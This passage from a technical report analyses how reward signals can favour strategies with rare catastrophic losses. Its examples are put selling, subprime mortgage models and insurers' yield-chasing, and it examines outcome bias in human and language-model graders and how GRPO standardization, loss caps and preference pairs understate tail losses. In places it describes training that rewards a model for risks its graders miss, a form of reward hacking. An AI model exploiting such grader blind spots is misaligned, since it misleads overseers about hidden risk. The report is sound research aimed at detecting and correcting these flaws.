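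Niederhoffer's funds and XIV are well known because they failed, so they cannot show how often option sellers fail. Estimating that would require a list of sellers drawn up before anyone knew their results. Hedge fund indexes have the opposite bias because they omit many failed funds. Lo's choice of years also matters, because the same strategy would have had a very different record if it had started in 1987.

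Selling puts can be prudent or reckless depending on how much capital backs the position. In the January 1996 trade, Jurek and Stafford's seller could have survived a fall of about 50% in the index by expiry, compared with about 20% for Lo's fund. A profit label does not include this difference. Dividing profit by capital makes the comparison more misleading in a calm period, because the seller with less capital has the higher return.

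The return that fairly compensates an investor for risk also depends on the rest of their portfolio. Jurek and Stafford calculated this return for an investor who already owned shares and put a large part of the portfolio into hedge funds. For an endowment with half its money in hedge funds, they got 6.9% to 8.7% a year above the interest rate, while a standard calculation based on market exposure gave about 3%. Hedge fund investors earned slightly over 6%. That beat the market by the standard measure, but by Jurek and Stafford's it was probably less than the risk was worth, although the shortfall was too small to be statistically reliable.

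### Mortgage models fitted to rising house prices

Mortgage lenders had far more recorded outcomes than any option seller. Each loan ends in repayment or default, and by 2005 there were records of millions of subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit. Analysts used these records to estimate how likely a new loan was to default, but nearly all the loans dated from years when American house prices were rising.

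Rising house prices make risky loans look safe. A borrower who can no longer pay can sell the house for more than the debt, or replace the loan with a new and larger one. Either way, the first lender gets the money back and the loan counts as a success. Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2009), in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, point out that one borrower could refinance several times before defaulting. Each loan except the last would then have a positive label in the data.

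Gerardi and colleagues went back to the information available at the end of 2004 and asked what an analyst could have predicted. They split the growth of foreclosures into two parts:

df/dt = (df/dp) × (dp/dt).

Here f is foreclosures, p is house prices and t is time. The first factor is how strongly foreclosures respond to prices, and the second is how fast prices change. Analysts could have been wrong about either.

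To test the first factor, the researchers fitted a standard default model to loans from 2000 to 2004 and used it to forecast defaults on loans made in 2004 and 2005. They gave the model the actual later house prices, interest rates and unemployment, so it did not have to predict the crash. It forecast that 7.9% of the 2004 loans and 9.3% of the 2005 loans would default within three years, an increase of 18%. The real increase was far larger, because fewer of the 2004 loans defaulted than forecast and many more of the 2005 loans did.

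The model correctly predicted that defaults would rise but greatly underestimated how much. Data from a rising market gave some information about the effect of falling prices, because house prices rose faster in some places than in others and borrowers with less equity (the home's value minus the debt) defaulted more often. But the model had to extrapolate to borrowers who owed more than their homes were worth, because data on Massachusetts homeowners from 2000 to 2004 included too few of them for Gerardi and colleagues to estimate their behavior separately.

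Older records from Massachusetts did include a crash, in which house prices fell by more than 20% between 1988 and 1992. Of the homeowners who bought in 1990, 4.8% eventually lost their homes to foreclosure, compared with fewer than 1% of those who bought in any year from 1996 to 2002. The records also follow each household through every refinancing, so a replaced loan does not count as a success. As far as Gerardi and colleagues could tell, the industry did not use them widely. Even these records included few of the borrowers who would be most exposed to the next crash, because few people in the early 1990s had bought homes with subprime loans.

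The larger mistake concerned the second factor, the future path of house prices. In August 2005 a large investment bank published an analysis predicting that a typical bundle of subprime loans would lose 17% in a "meltdown" in which house prices fell by 5%. By the time Gerardi and colleagues wrote, market prices implied losses of 18.3%. The bank's estimate was close to that figure, but the bank had given the meltdown a probability of only 5%.

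A single crash cannot show that 5% was too low, because events with a probability of 5% do sometimes happen. The loan data could not show whether the estimate was too low either. Data on millions of loans can show how borrowers respond to prices, since borrowers and towns differ, but a national fall in prices is one event that affects all of them.

### When lenders change their behavior

Falling house prices affected many mortgages at once, but they may not have been the only reason the models failed. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) argue that the meaning of the data changed because lenders changed how they chose borrowers.

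During the boom, lenders increasingly sold their mortgages to investors, a practice called securitization. Investors could see a borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value, but not what a loan officer learned in an interview, such as whether the borrower's job was secure. Collecting that information costs money, and a lender who plans to sell the loan has little reason to pay for it. A borrower with a given credit score might therefore have been riskier in 2006 than in 1998, when loan officers would have turned away more of the risky applicants.

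Rajan and colleagues tested this by fitting a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when securitization was less common, and applying it to later loans. The model predicted too few defaults, and the error grew as securitization increased. The error was largest for borrowers with low credit scores, little paperwork, or loans that were large relative to the value of their homes. A loan officer's judgment would have been most useful for these borrowers. Interest rates also came to depend more on information investors could see. Credit scores and loan size explained 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006.

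Two results help distinguish this explanation from the common shock. The model already predicted too few defaults on loans from 2001 to 2004, while house prices were still rising. About half of the error also remained when Rajan and colleagues included each state's change in house prices over the two years after a loan and updated the model with more recent loans. They also used the earliest loans to predict defaults on loans from 1999 and 2000, before securitization had grown so much, and the average error was close to zero.

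Gerardi and colleagues put more weight on house prices. They found that the visible decline in lending standards was too small to explain the rise in defaults, and that most of the uncertainty about losses came from uncertainty about prices. They accept that their models often predicted too few defaults. That could be because lending standards had worsened in ways the data did not show, or because the models underestimated how steeply defaults rise when prices fall. Underestimating the effect of prices could also explain some of the half of the error that Rajan and colleagues attribute to lenders, since a statewide average can miss a severe local fall in prices.

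Similar models also failed after most securitization had stopped, so securitization cannot be the whole explanation. Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, used American mortgages made between 2004 and 2016 to predict which borrowers would fall seriously behind within two years. They tested logistic regression, the traditional method, and a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. Both could be very inaccurate on loans from years other than those they were trained on, including years when private securitization had almost disappeared. Kiefer and Mayock attribute this to changes in how a borrower's characteristics at the start of a loan relate to later events, such as a fall in the value of the home.

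They also trained the models on loans from a mixture of good and bad years. This generally made logistic regression more stable but had little effect on the random forest. Adding crisis years to the training data may therefore help a flexible model less than developers hope, although a random forest that predicts mortgage defaults is very different from a language model trained by reinforcement learning.

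### Insurers and the highest-yielding bonds

American insurance companies had an incentive to take risks that their regulator's categories did not measure. Becker and Ivashina divide the extra yield of a corporate bond over a government bond into parts, which can be written as

extra yield = default losses implied by the rating + [default losses the rating misses + risk premium] + alpha.

The risk premium is the extra return investors demand for bearing the risk of losses at bad times. A manager judged against bonds with the same rating can beat that benchmark by finding underpriced bonds, which have a positive alpha, or by buying bonds that are more exposed to losses at bad times. Both raise the yield, but the second requires no skill.

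Accounting rules made yield an especially generous measure of performance. For most of their bonds, insurers record income according to the yield at purchase, even if the market price later falls, as long as the bond does not default. They could therefore record the extra yield on riskier bonds as income from the first day.

Becker and Ivashina tested whether insurers responded to this by comparing their bond purchases from 2004 to 2010 with those of mutual funds and pension funds, which do not face the same capital rules. They sorted bonds rated AAA to BBB by yield within each of the regulator's risk classes. Before the crisis, insurers accounted for 63% of the three groups' combined holdings in the lowest-yielding quarter of bonds and 86% in the highest-yielding quarter. Insurers preferred the safer classes, which had lower capital requirements, but within a class they favored higher-yielding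 bonds, whose extra risk did not increase the requirement.

High-yielding bonds can also be harder to sell, and insurers might have chosen them because they did not need to sell quickly. Becker and Ivashina also looked at later trading, comparing bonds from the same company in the same quarter and controlling for how actively investors traded them. Insurers still bought more of the higher-yielding bonds. The pattern did not appear among low-rated bonds. It disappeared in the second half of 2007 and returned in the second half of 2009, which would be hard to explain by a fixed preference or a special talent for picking bonds.

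Among bonds issued between 2004 and 2007, the ones insurers favored did not earn better returns either. Their returns were slightly lower than those of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance, and varied much more from month to month, with a standard deviation of 1.57 percentage points compared with 0.86. Grading a model on promised yield would have taught it to reach for yield, but grading it on actual market returns from those years would have given it little reward for doing so, even without a crash in the data.

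Market prices also reflected some of the risk that the rating classes did not capture. A credit default swap is a contract that pays out if a borrower defaults, so its price reflects how likely investors think a default is. Within the regulator's safest class, the 25% of companies with the lowest swap prices had a 1% chance of being downgraded to a lower class in the next quarter, compared with 6% for the 25% with the highest prices.

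Between June 2008 and February 2009, the shares of listed insurers lost an average of 46%, about the same as the market. Those that had reached further for yield did worse. Insurers whose bonds yielded an average of 0.18 percentage points more before the crisis, a typical difference between companies, tended to lose an additional 14.6% of their share value. The connection remained after Becker and Ivashina allowed for each insurer's usual exposure to the market. It doesn't prove that the corporate bonds caused the losses, since insurers that took more risk with bonds may also have taken more elsewhere, such as in mortgage securities.

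Insurers with the least capital above the legal minimum bought the highest-yielding bonds, so the firms least able to absorb a loss took the most risk. The argument that selling insurance is fair if the seller can pay therefore applies poorly to these companies. Among listed insurers, those with large shareholders who could monitor the managers reached for yield less.

Insurers later did something similar with collateralized loan obligations, which bundle corporate loans and divide them into slices of differing risk. *Insurance companies and the growth of corporate loans securitization* (2022) reports that insurers' holdings grew almost ninefold in a decade, to $125 billion in 2019. The insurers preferred the middle slices, rated Aa to Baa, to the safest, rated AAA. The study attributes this preference to the same kind of coarse capital rules.

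## Whether human and model graders see past a good result

A grader who can see what a trader holds does not have to rely on the profit. If the trader made 1 by selling puts that had a 1% chance of losing 150, the grader can work out that the position loses money on average and give less credit for the gain. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people make this correction when they know the odds, and found that most make it only partly and some don't make it at all.

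### Judging a decision by its result

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, define outcome bias as letting a result affect one's judgment of a decision in ways that are irrelevant to the decision's quality. They accept that results are often fair evidence. If a grader does not know what the decision maker knew, a bad result is some evidence that the decision maker accepted bad odds. People can also learn from results about the odds of similar future decisions, as when drawing cards from a deck of unknown composition.

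In the put-selling example, the result is fair evidence about the trader's choice. Only selling puts earns 1, so a grader who knows the two options but can't see which one the trader chose can tell from a gain of 1 that the trader made the worse choice.

Baron and Hershey isolated outcome bias by telling their graders everything the decision maker had known, including the probabilities. This also separates it from hindsight bias, in which knowing a result changes people's estimate of how likely it was.

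In the first of five experiments, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One case concerned a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it killed 8% of patients. The students rated the physician's decision to operate 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the cases, a good result raised the rating by 0.70. The true effect may be larger, because each student saw both versions of a case and many said they had simply repeated their earlier answer. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 people, did not show each person both versions and again found that results affected the ratings.

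In another of the experiments, forty people rated choices between monetary gambles on a scale from −30 to 30. They knew that a fair roulette wheel determined the results and that the person choosing had no extra information. In one case, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. He would learn how the gamble turned out whichever option he took.

| The man's choice | Average rating if the gamble paid off | Average rating if it did not |
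|---|---|---|
| The gamble | 7.5 | −6.5 |
| The certain $200 | 9.3 | 15.1 |

Graders rated the gamble 14 points higher when it paid off than when it didn't. They also rated the safe choice about 6 points lower, although the man received $200 either way. They preferred the safe choice in both cases, but its lead shrank from 21.6 points to 1.8 when the gamble paid off. A put seller in a calm month would benefit from both effects, since graders would credit the gain and mark down anyone who held cash for missing it.

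Telling graders to ignore results may not be enough. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students in the first experiment whether results should count, and seven said no but still gave higher ratings after good results. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the results, but all four had favored the successes.

The last experiment gave graders a good reason to prefer the person who lost. Another student chose twice between an ordinary deck, half of it red, and a mystery deck whose mix of colors was unknown. A red card won $20 for both the student and the grader. The student tried the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests the mystery deck has few red ones, but not after a red card. Of the 29 graders who read that the student had won both times, 13 became more willing to let the student choose for them and 1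 became less willing. Of the 29 who read that the student had lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

### Paying people who invest for others

The bias seen in medical cases and card games also appears when people pay for investment decisions. In a laboratory in Tilburg, 67 pairs of students played client and investment agent for five rounds. Each round, the agent divided 100 points of the client's money between a safe asset that earned nothing and a risky one that had a one-third chance of gaining 250% and otherwise lost everything. The client saw how much the agent had put at risk and could then pay the agent up to 100 points from a separate account.

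About half of the clients set the reward before they learned the result, and they gave an average of 19 points whether the investment later succeeded or failed. The clients who already knew the result gave 28.8 points after a success and 10.5 after a failure.

Each additional point at risk raised the reward by about 0.46 points after a success, but made no clear difference after a failure. An agent who took more risk could therefore expect a larger reward if they succeeded and no additional penalty if they failed. The clients had complete information about the risk, but mostly used it to reward agents who had taken more risk and been lucky.

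One possible explanation is that clients who had just made money wanted to share it. A second experiment removed this motive by asking 297 people online to rate an imaginary adviser, with separate questions about the decision and its result. Those who did not know the result gave an average of 4.4 out of 7 for investing $1,500 of their $10,000 in the risky asset and 2.4 for investing $8,500. Success raised the ratings of both decisions more than failure lowered them.

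Clients in a third experiment, in Heidelberg, told their agents beforehand how much risk they wanted. On a satisfaction scale where 0 is neutral, they gave an average score of 0.6 to agents who followed the request and lost, and 1.1 to agents who ignored it and won.

Graders can look past a result more easily when they are sure what a good decision would have been. *Can advisors eliminate the outcome bias in judgements and outcome-based emotions?* describes another investment experiment, in which some participants received advice that removed their doubts about the quality of a decision. The advice could eliminate outcome bias in their judgments, especially after bad results. A grader of real trades rarely has that certainty, because nobody knows the true odds of a crash.

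### Graders who choose to look

*Understanding Outcome Bias* (Brownback and Kuhn, 2019) tests two simple remedies: letting graders avoid learning the result, and using graders with no stake in it. The graders judged agents on effort they could see, so the experiment shows how luck distorts the grading of something visible, but not how people grade risk.

In one experiment, a client won $6 if a die landed on a winning number. The client started with one winning number, and an agent could buy up to four more for the client at 50 cents each. After seeing how many the agent had bought, the client could pay 25 cents for every dollar taken from the agent's earnings, up to $4. Clients who saw the roll before deciding took 67 cents less from agents whose number came up than from equally generous agents whose number did not. Bad luck cost an agent as much as a 1.4-standard-deviation drop in effort.

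Seeing the result also seemed to make clients give less weight to effort. Each number an agent bought reduced the penalty by 36 cents when clients knew the result and by 57 cents when they didn't, though the difference was marginally significant.

Few clients protected themselves from this. When they could choose to see the die before or after setting the penalty, about 90% looked before if it was free, and 30% did even when it cost 25 cents. The agents understood the bias better. Those who could decide what the client saw revealed 85% of the good results and 46% of the bad ones.

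Neutral graders, who had no money at stake, were just as biased relative to how much they cared about effort. Brownback and Kuhn also showed outsiders a single round and asked them to guess how generous the agent was on average over all rounds. The outsiders guessed higher for lucky agents, even though they could see exactly how many numbers the agent had bought. This suggests that people read luck as a sign of character, and disappointment over lost money is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

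### When the worse choice usually wins

Of these experiments, the closest to the put-selling example are those that Moritz Loewenfeld designed to test whether outcome bias can make a bad choice pay. In Loewenfeld (2025), in *Outcome bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting*, the plan for one of them, an agent chooses between two lotteries for a client, who sees the choice and can award a £10 bonus. One pair of lotteries has these payoffs:

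| Equally likely state | Better lottery | Worse lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £20.80 | £0.10 |
| 2 | £9.80 | £20.00 |
| 3 | £0.90 | £9.00 |
| Average | £10.50 | £9.70 |

The better lottery offers the worse one's three prizes, each increased by 80 pence, so anyone who prefers more money should choose it. But the worse lottery pays more in two of the three states. A client who awards the bonus based on which lottery paid more will reward the wrong choice two-thirds of the time.

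Loewenfeld (2024) reports in *Essays on correlation-sensitivity in economic decision-making* that clients in an earlier laboratory version did tend to pay this way. Most agents expected this, but only the strategically sophisticated ones tended to choose the worse lottery as a result. The same incentives appeared in online versions with a broad US population and persisted after clients saw the consequences of their bonus decisions and could revise them.

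Loewenfeld's model gives each client a degree of outcome bias, λ, between 0 and 1. The client's view of how much better one choice was than another is

λ × (difference in results) + (1 − λ) × (difference in expected value).

The formula can be applied to the put-selling example, with results valued in plain money. In a calm month cash earns 1 less than selling puts, but its expected value is 0.51 higher. The client's view of cash is therefore

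−λ + 0.51(1 − λ) = 0.51 − 1.51λ,

which is positive only if λ is below 0.34. A client who gives the result less than about a third of the weight will correctly prefer cash even in a window with no crash. With more weight on the result, the client will prefer selling puts in 99 months out of 100 despite knowing the exact odds.

Loewenfeld's estimates suggest that real clients are either fully biased or not biased at all, and that people who did worse on measures of cognitive sophistication are more biased. A panel that averaged its members' scores would then favor selling puts in calm months if more than 34% of its members were fully biased.

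None of these experiments includes a loss as rare and as large as the one in the put-selling example. The rarest bad result was cancer, which had a 5% chance in one of Baron and Hershey's medical cases. In the experiments with money, the chance of a bad result was never below one in six, and no loss was close to 150 times the usual gain. Graders might be more careful when they can see such a loss among the possible results, or they might treat a 1% chance as zero.

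### Language models as graders

Developers increasingly use language models to grade the work of other models, including financial analysis. A short search of work published up to December 2026 found no direct test of outcome bias in these judges, whether or not the cases involved a rare large loss. This report therefore has no effect sizes to compare with the human results, only evidence about related problems.

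The bias closest to judging a decision by its result is "fallacy oversight", in which a judge overlooks errors in the reasoning because the final answer is correct. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists it among the biases used to test seven language-model judges. In mathematics, a correct answer is at least good evidence of sound reasoning, but a month's profit from selling puts is almost no evidence of whether the decision was sound. A judge that had learned to trust final answers could also trust profits when grading financial decisions.

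More general tests show that models share some human biases. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) found behavior consistent with cognitive biases in 17.8% to 57.3% of judgment and decision situations. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang et al., 2025) studied the tendency to judge an option more favorably after choosing it. The bias grew with models' perceived control and may be weaker in larger models. Some models still evaluated options better than the 284 people in the comparison. Neither study gives a figure for outcome bias, but their results make it unsafe to assume that a model judge is free of it.

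In *Multi-Dimensional Behavioral Evaluation of Agentic Stock Prediction Systems* (2026), GPT 5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the behavior of a stock-prediction system. All three gave it 4 or 5 on every dimension in a calm episode, when the VIX averaged 13.2. In another episode, the VIX rose from 18 to 29 in five days and the system reacted a day late. GPT 5.4 gave it a 2 for risk calibration, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it a 3 and judged the delay acceptable. The lower scores may have been deserved, since the system behaved differently in the two episodes. But the calm episode showed little about how the system handled risk, and all three models still gave it high marks for risk calibration.

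An obvious precaution is to have the judge grade the decision before anyone knows the result. *ValueBlindBench* (2026), a test of judges that grade investment arguments in this way, warns that they tend to reward long and confident writing whether or not the judgment behind it is sound. Developers who use an untested judge's grades instead of profits may remove a known source of noise but introduce a bias they don't know about. Automated checks of a model's reasoning during training carry the same risk.

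Hiding the result from a model grader may not work for past decisions. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) reviews evidence that language models can reproduce historical market outcomes from memory. A model grading a put sold in July 1998, for example, may have been trained on accounts of Russia's default that August. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) examined 164 papers on language models in finance and found that only 26.8% acknowledged the risk of using information from after the decision. Its list of five biases does not include outcome bias.

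Researchers could easily test this directly by describing the put-selling example to a judge, with its exact odds, and asking for a grade after a gain of 1, after a loss of 150, and with no result given. Any difference between the three grades would be outcome bias.

### When one event decides every result

Experiments on outcome bias usually give each decision its own random draw, which makes the bias less harmful on average. In the Tilburg experiment, clients who knew the results paid an average of 28.8 points after a success and 10.5 after a failure. About a third of investments should succeed, so these clients would pay (28.8 + 2 × 10.5)/3, or 16.6 points, on average. This is not far below the 19 points that clients paid without knowing the results. Individual agents got too much or too little, but the errors largely canceled out.

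Errors from luck would not cancel out if a single random draw decided every investment in a round. All the agents would get about 29 points in a good round and about 11 in a bad one. Grading more decisions from the same round would not reduce the error, just as more outcome labels from one month add little evidence about crashes. Hiring more graders doesn't help either, because they all see the same lucky results.

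Brownback and Kuhn cite field evidence that competent but unlucky chief executives were more likely to be punished for market shocks than incompetent but lucky ones.

Graders who look at positions one at a time may also fail to notice that many of them are the same bet. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) found that a language model making trades strongly favored pairs of shares that moved closely together, and justified them with reasons about each company separately. A grader that reasoned the same way could approve a thousand put sales, each with a sensible explanation, without noticing that a single crash would hit them all.

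## How training algorithms shrink a rare large loss

Suppose a developer has solved the problems described so far. Crashes appear in the data at their true frequency of one month in a hundred, and every reward is the actual profit, so no grader can misjudge it. In these data, selling puts loses 0.51 a month on average and holding cash earns 0, so training should favor cash.

But training algorithms rarely use raw profits. They rank, cap or rescale them, or subtract an average, usually to keep training stable. Several of these steps shrink the loss of 150 relative to the gain of 1. Once the loss counts for less than 99 times as much as the gain, training favors selling puts. The calculations below for the put-selling example are this report's own, and the papers cited alongside them study other tasks.

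### Preference pairs

A developer can show a model two answers and say only which one did better. The usual way to turn such pairs into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each option i a score uᵢ and, as *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (2020) sets out, assumes that

P(i beats j) = e^uᵢ / (e^uᵢ + e^uⱼ).

The difference between two options' scores is the logarithm of the odds that the first beats the second. Developers normally fit the model by choosing the scores that make the observed rankings most probable. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) analyzes this method.

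In the put-selling example, selling beats cash in 99 months out of 100. The fitted lead of selling over cash is

ln(0.99/0.01) = ln 99 = 4.6.

A language model trained to earn a high score would sell puts. The lead would be 4.6 whether the crash cost 2 or 2 million, because the calculation doesn't include the size of the loss.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves more generally that when rankings depend on a factor missing from the scoring model's inputs, Bradley-Terry fitting orders the options by Borda count, which is their average probability of beating the others. This order can differ from the order of expected values. Here the missing factor is whether a crash is coming.

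Collecting more pairs does not help. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) treat a pretrained model as a set of m strategies, and training decides which strategy handles each query. They prove that, even with unlimited, error-free rankings collected during training, any algorithm that learns only from rankings will in some cases produce a model that falls short of the best achievable one by a factor that grows at least in proportion to √m. In one of their examples, the strategy with the highest total value does not rank first on any query, and the Borda count does not select it. They expect rankings to work against robust strategies in particular. Holding cash is one such strategy, since it ranks first only in the rare month when selling puts loses heavily.

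*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) finds that no method using rankings alone can always select the best model, because rankings do not record how much better one answer is than another.

Ranking the two decisions by total profit over longer periods gives erratic results. Over 100 months, cash comes out ahead 63% of the time, because a single crash wipes out all the gains from selling puts. Over 152 months, selling puts comes out ahead 55% of the time, because 151 monthly gains are just enough to cover one crash. A grader who ranked the decisions by expected value would always put cash first.

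### Caps on losses

Extreme rewards can destabilize training, so a developer may cap them. If the reward never records a loss larger than L, the average reward for selling puts is

0.99 − 0.01 × L,

which is positive for any cap below 99. A cap of 50 gives an average of +0.49, the same as if a crash really cost only 50. A cap between 99 and 150 leaves the average negative but makes the strategy look less harmful than it is.

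Caps can also distort probability forecasts. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, trained a language model to search the news and forecast the outcomes of prediction-market questions. One reward they tested, the logarithmic score, falls without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero, so they counted any probability below 0.001 as 0.001. They prove that with this cap, if an event's true probability is below 0.001, forecasting zero earns a higher average score than forecasting the true probability.

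The same problem affects probabilities somewhat above the cutoff. Forecasting a monthly crash as impossible scores better than giving its true probability whenever that probability is below about 0.27%, or one crash in 31 years. The 1% crash in the put-selling example is frequent enough to avoid this problem. Ye and colleagues used the Brier score, which needs no such cutoff, for their main results.

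### Subtracting an average

Suppose that a group of answers proposes different portfolios for the same period. The return of portfolio i is

rᵢ = βᵢM + εᵢ,

where M is the return of the market, βᵢ is the portfolio's exposure and εᵢ is everything specific to its holdings. Subtracting the group's average return leaves

rᵢ − r̄ = (βᵢ − β̄)M + (εᵢ − ε̄),

where a bar marks an average over the group. The market return M disappears only if every portfolio has the same exposure, so the claim by Sun and colleagues that comparison within a group removes the market trend holds only in that case. Otherwise, as in the earlier example, a rising market rewards above-average exposure.

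Subtracting the return of an index, which has an exposure of 1, leaves (βᵢ − 1)M. If the reward consists only of profit and the algorithm already subtracts the group average, also subtracting the index return doesn't change the result, because the index return is the same for every answer in the group and cancels.

Even so, subtracting an average does not by itself make a losing strategy look profitable. Ye and colleagues prove that, for forecasts, subtracting the average of G answers multiplies the expected update by (1 − 1/G) and leaves its direction unchanged. The same algebra applies to profits. If crashes appear at their true frequency, the average push on selling puts is still negative. The average push toward exposure equals (βᵢ − β̄) times the market's true average return. That return is a real gain, but it is compensation for bearing risk, not evidence of skill at picking shares.

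Comparing answers within a group also teaches the model nothing when all eight answers sell puts, even in a crash, because each answer's reward equals the group average. If a model sells puts in 99% of its answers, all eight will do so 92% of the time, so most crashes would leave it unchanged.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

The original GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, a step called standardization. The table shows the result for the earlier group of six put sellers and two cash holders, all facing the same market.

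| Reward for selling puts | Calm month | Crash month | Average at the true odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | +1 | −150 | −0.51 |
| After subtracting the group average | +0.25 | −37.5 | −0.13 |
| After dividing by the standard deviation | +0.58 | −0.58 | +0.57 |

In a crash, the differences between answers are 150 times as large as in a calm month, but so is the standard deviation. Dividing one by the other produces updates of equal size in opposite directions. If a share s of the answers sells puts, the average push on selling is

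√((1 − s)/s) × (0.99 − 0.01).

The second factor is 0.98, but it would be −0.51 if calculated from the true average profit. The push stays positive as long as crashes happen in fewer than half of all months, no matter how much they cost.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that when a group has two answers, standardization keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. The algorithm is then learning from preference pairs, even if it appears to learn from the size of profits.

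If market exposure accounts for nearly all the differences in reward within a group, standardization also cancels the size of the market's move, so only its direction affects what the model learns. A market that rises by 1% in 60% of periods and falls by 2% in the other 40% loses 0.2% per period on average, but standardized rewards favor high exposure to it because it rises more often than it falls.

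The cancellation is exact only if a crash enlarges all the differences within a group by the same factor. Sun and colleagues standardize eight answers that share one market outcome, but their model chooses among many stocks, so a crash would change the ranking of the answers as well as the gaps between them. The cancellation also depends on standardizing each month separately. Dividing all the rewards in a large batch of months by one number would preserve the ratio of 150 to 1 if the batch contained crashes at the right rate.

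GRPO's inventors designed it for mathematics, where standardizing rewards is less dangerous. A mathematical problem has a fixed correct answer, so dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each problem counts but not which answer is better. With right-or-wrong rewards, the division gives extra weight to the easiest and hardest problems, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026). *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends it as an automatic adjustment of the step size. In a market, the same decision earns different rewards in different months, so the division changes how much each possible outcome counts.

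Standardization can also enlarge trivial differences. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that it amplifies noise most for prompts whose answers earn nearly equal rewards. In quiet markets, where portfolio returns may differ by a few hundredths of a percent, dividing by the standard deviation turns these differences into full-sized updates.

### The probability that training acts on

Ye and colleagues derived a formula for this distortion in probability forecasts. They assume a strictly proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, under which a forecaster does best by reporting the true probabilities. With standardized rewards, each update instead pushes the forecast toward a tilted distribution,

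q̃ₖ = [qₖ/(σₖ + c)] / Σⱼ [qⱼ/(σⱼ + c)].

Here qₖ is the true probability of outcome k, σₖ is the standard deviation of the model's scores when outcome k happens, and c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Outcomes that spread the scores widely get less weight. The tilted distribution matches the true one only if the spread is the same for every outcome.

By analogy, the formula gives the crash probability on which a standardized put seller would in effect be trained. A crash spreads the rewards 150 times as widely as a calm month does, so the tilted probability of a crash is

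(0.01/150) / (0.01/150 + 0.99/1) = 1/14,851,

or about 1 in 14,850. Training would treat a crash that comes about once in eight years as one that comes about once in 1,240 years. At those odds, selling puts would earn an average of 0.99 a month and would be an excellent strategy.

This is only an analogy, because the published result concerns probability forecasts, not trades. That result also describes a single update, with the evidence held fixed and a very large group of answers. For forecasts, the spreads σₖ change as the model learns, so the tilt changes too. In the put-selling example, the ratio of the spreads stays at 150 regardless of how many of the answers sell puts.

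Ye and colleagues prove that the tilt makes forecasts more extreme if the likelier outcomes have the smaller spreads, but in other cases it can flatten a forecast or move probability between outcomes. The put-selling example meets their condition, since the calm month is far likelier and has a far smaller spread.

### Experiments on standardization

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) compared GRPO with and without standardization on questions whose answers are partly random. Their first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories. Each category had a true probability of a "yes", drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. A very simple model chose a forecast between 1% and 99% and was rewarded by the forecast's logarithmic score.

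With standardization, the model forecast 1%, the lowest value possible, for every category with a true probability below one-half, and 99%, the highest, for every category above one-half. Without standardization, its forecasts were close to the true probabilities.

In the second experiment, Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell. They took the outcomes from laboratory data and tested the model on genes whose suppression it had not seen in training. They measured calibration error by sorting the forecasts into ten bins and averaging the gap between the predicted probability and the actual frequency.

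| | Calibration error, standardized | Calibration error, not standardized | Accuracy, standardized | Accuracy, not standardized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial questions | 0.239 | 0.002 | 75% | 75% |
| Gene experiments | 0.292 | 0.036 | 67% | 68% |

Accuracy, which counts only whether a forecast fell on the correct side of 50%, hardly changed, so a developer who checked nothing else would have missed the problem. Two other algorithms that do not standardize, PPO and RLOO, were also well calibrated in both experiments.

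Bereket and Leskovec explain the overconfidence as a feedback loop. As a model's forecasts cluster above 50%, its scores vary more when the event doesn't happen than when it does. Standardization divides the penalty for a non-event by this larger spread, which shrinks the penalty and pushes the forecasts higher. Clipping, which limits how far one GRPO update can move the model, had no such effect. Tightening the limit from 0.2 to 0.001 left the calibration error of standardized GRPO at 0.239.

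The gene result probably overstates what a careful developer would see. The standardized model's score on validation data began to fall early in training, but Bereket and Leskovec tested a late version to learn where training would lead. Their data also contained few rare events. Strong gene effects are naturally rare, but they balanced the gene experiments between strong effects and no effect. The models also could not give a forecast below 1%.

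Ye and colleagues ran a similar test on a much larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters. They trained it on 1,028 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket and tested it on 230 later ones, which closed between March and May 2026. The two training runs in each pair differed only in whether they divided by the standard deviation. With the Brier score as the reward, the final Brier loss (lower is better) was 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it. With the logarithmic reward, the losses were 0.779 and 0.687. Accuracy did not differ significantly in either pair.

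Some of the first gap came from unusable forecasts, which each received the worst possible score. The standardized model gave 121 of them out of 3,188, compared with 3 for the other model. But in the logarithmic pair the numbers were 10 and 13, and the gap was just as large. The standardized models also did significantly worse when Ye and colleagues counted only the cases where both models gave valid forecasts. They did worse mainly because their probabilities were too extreme.

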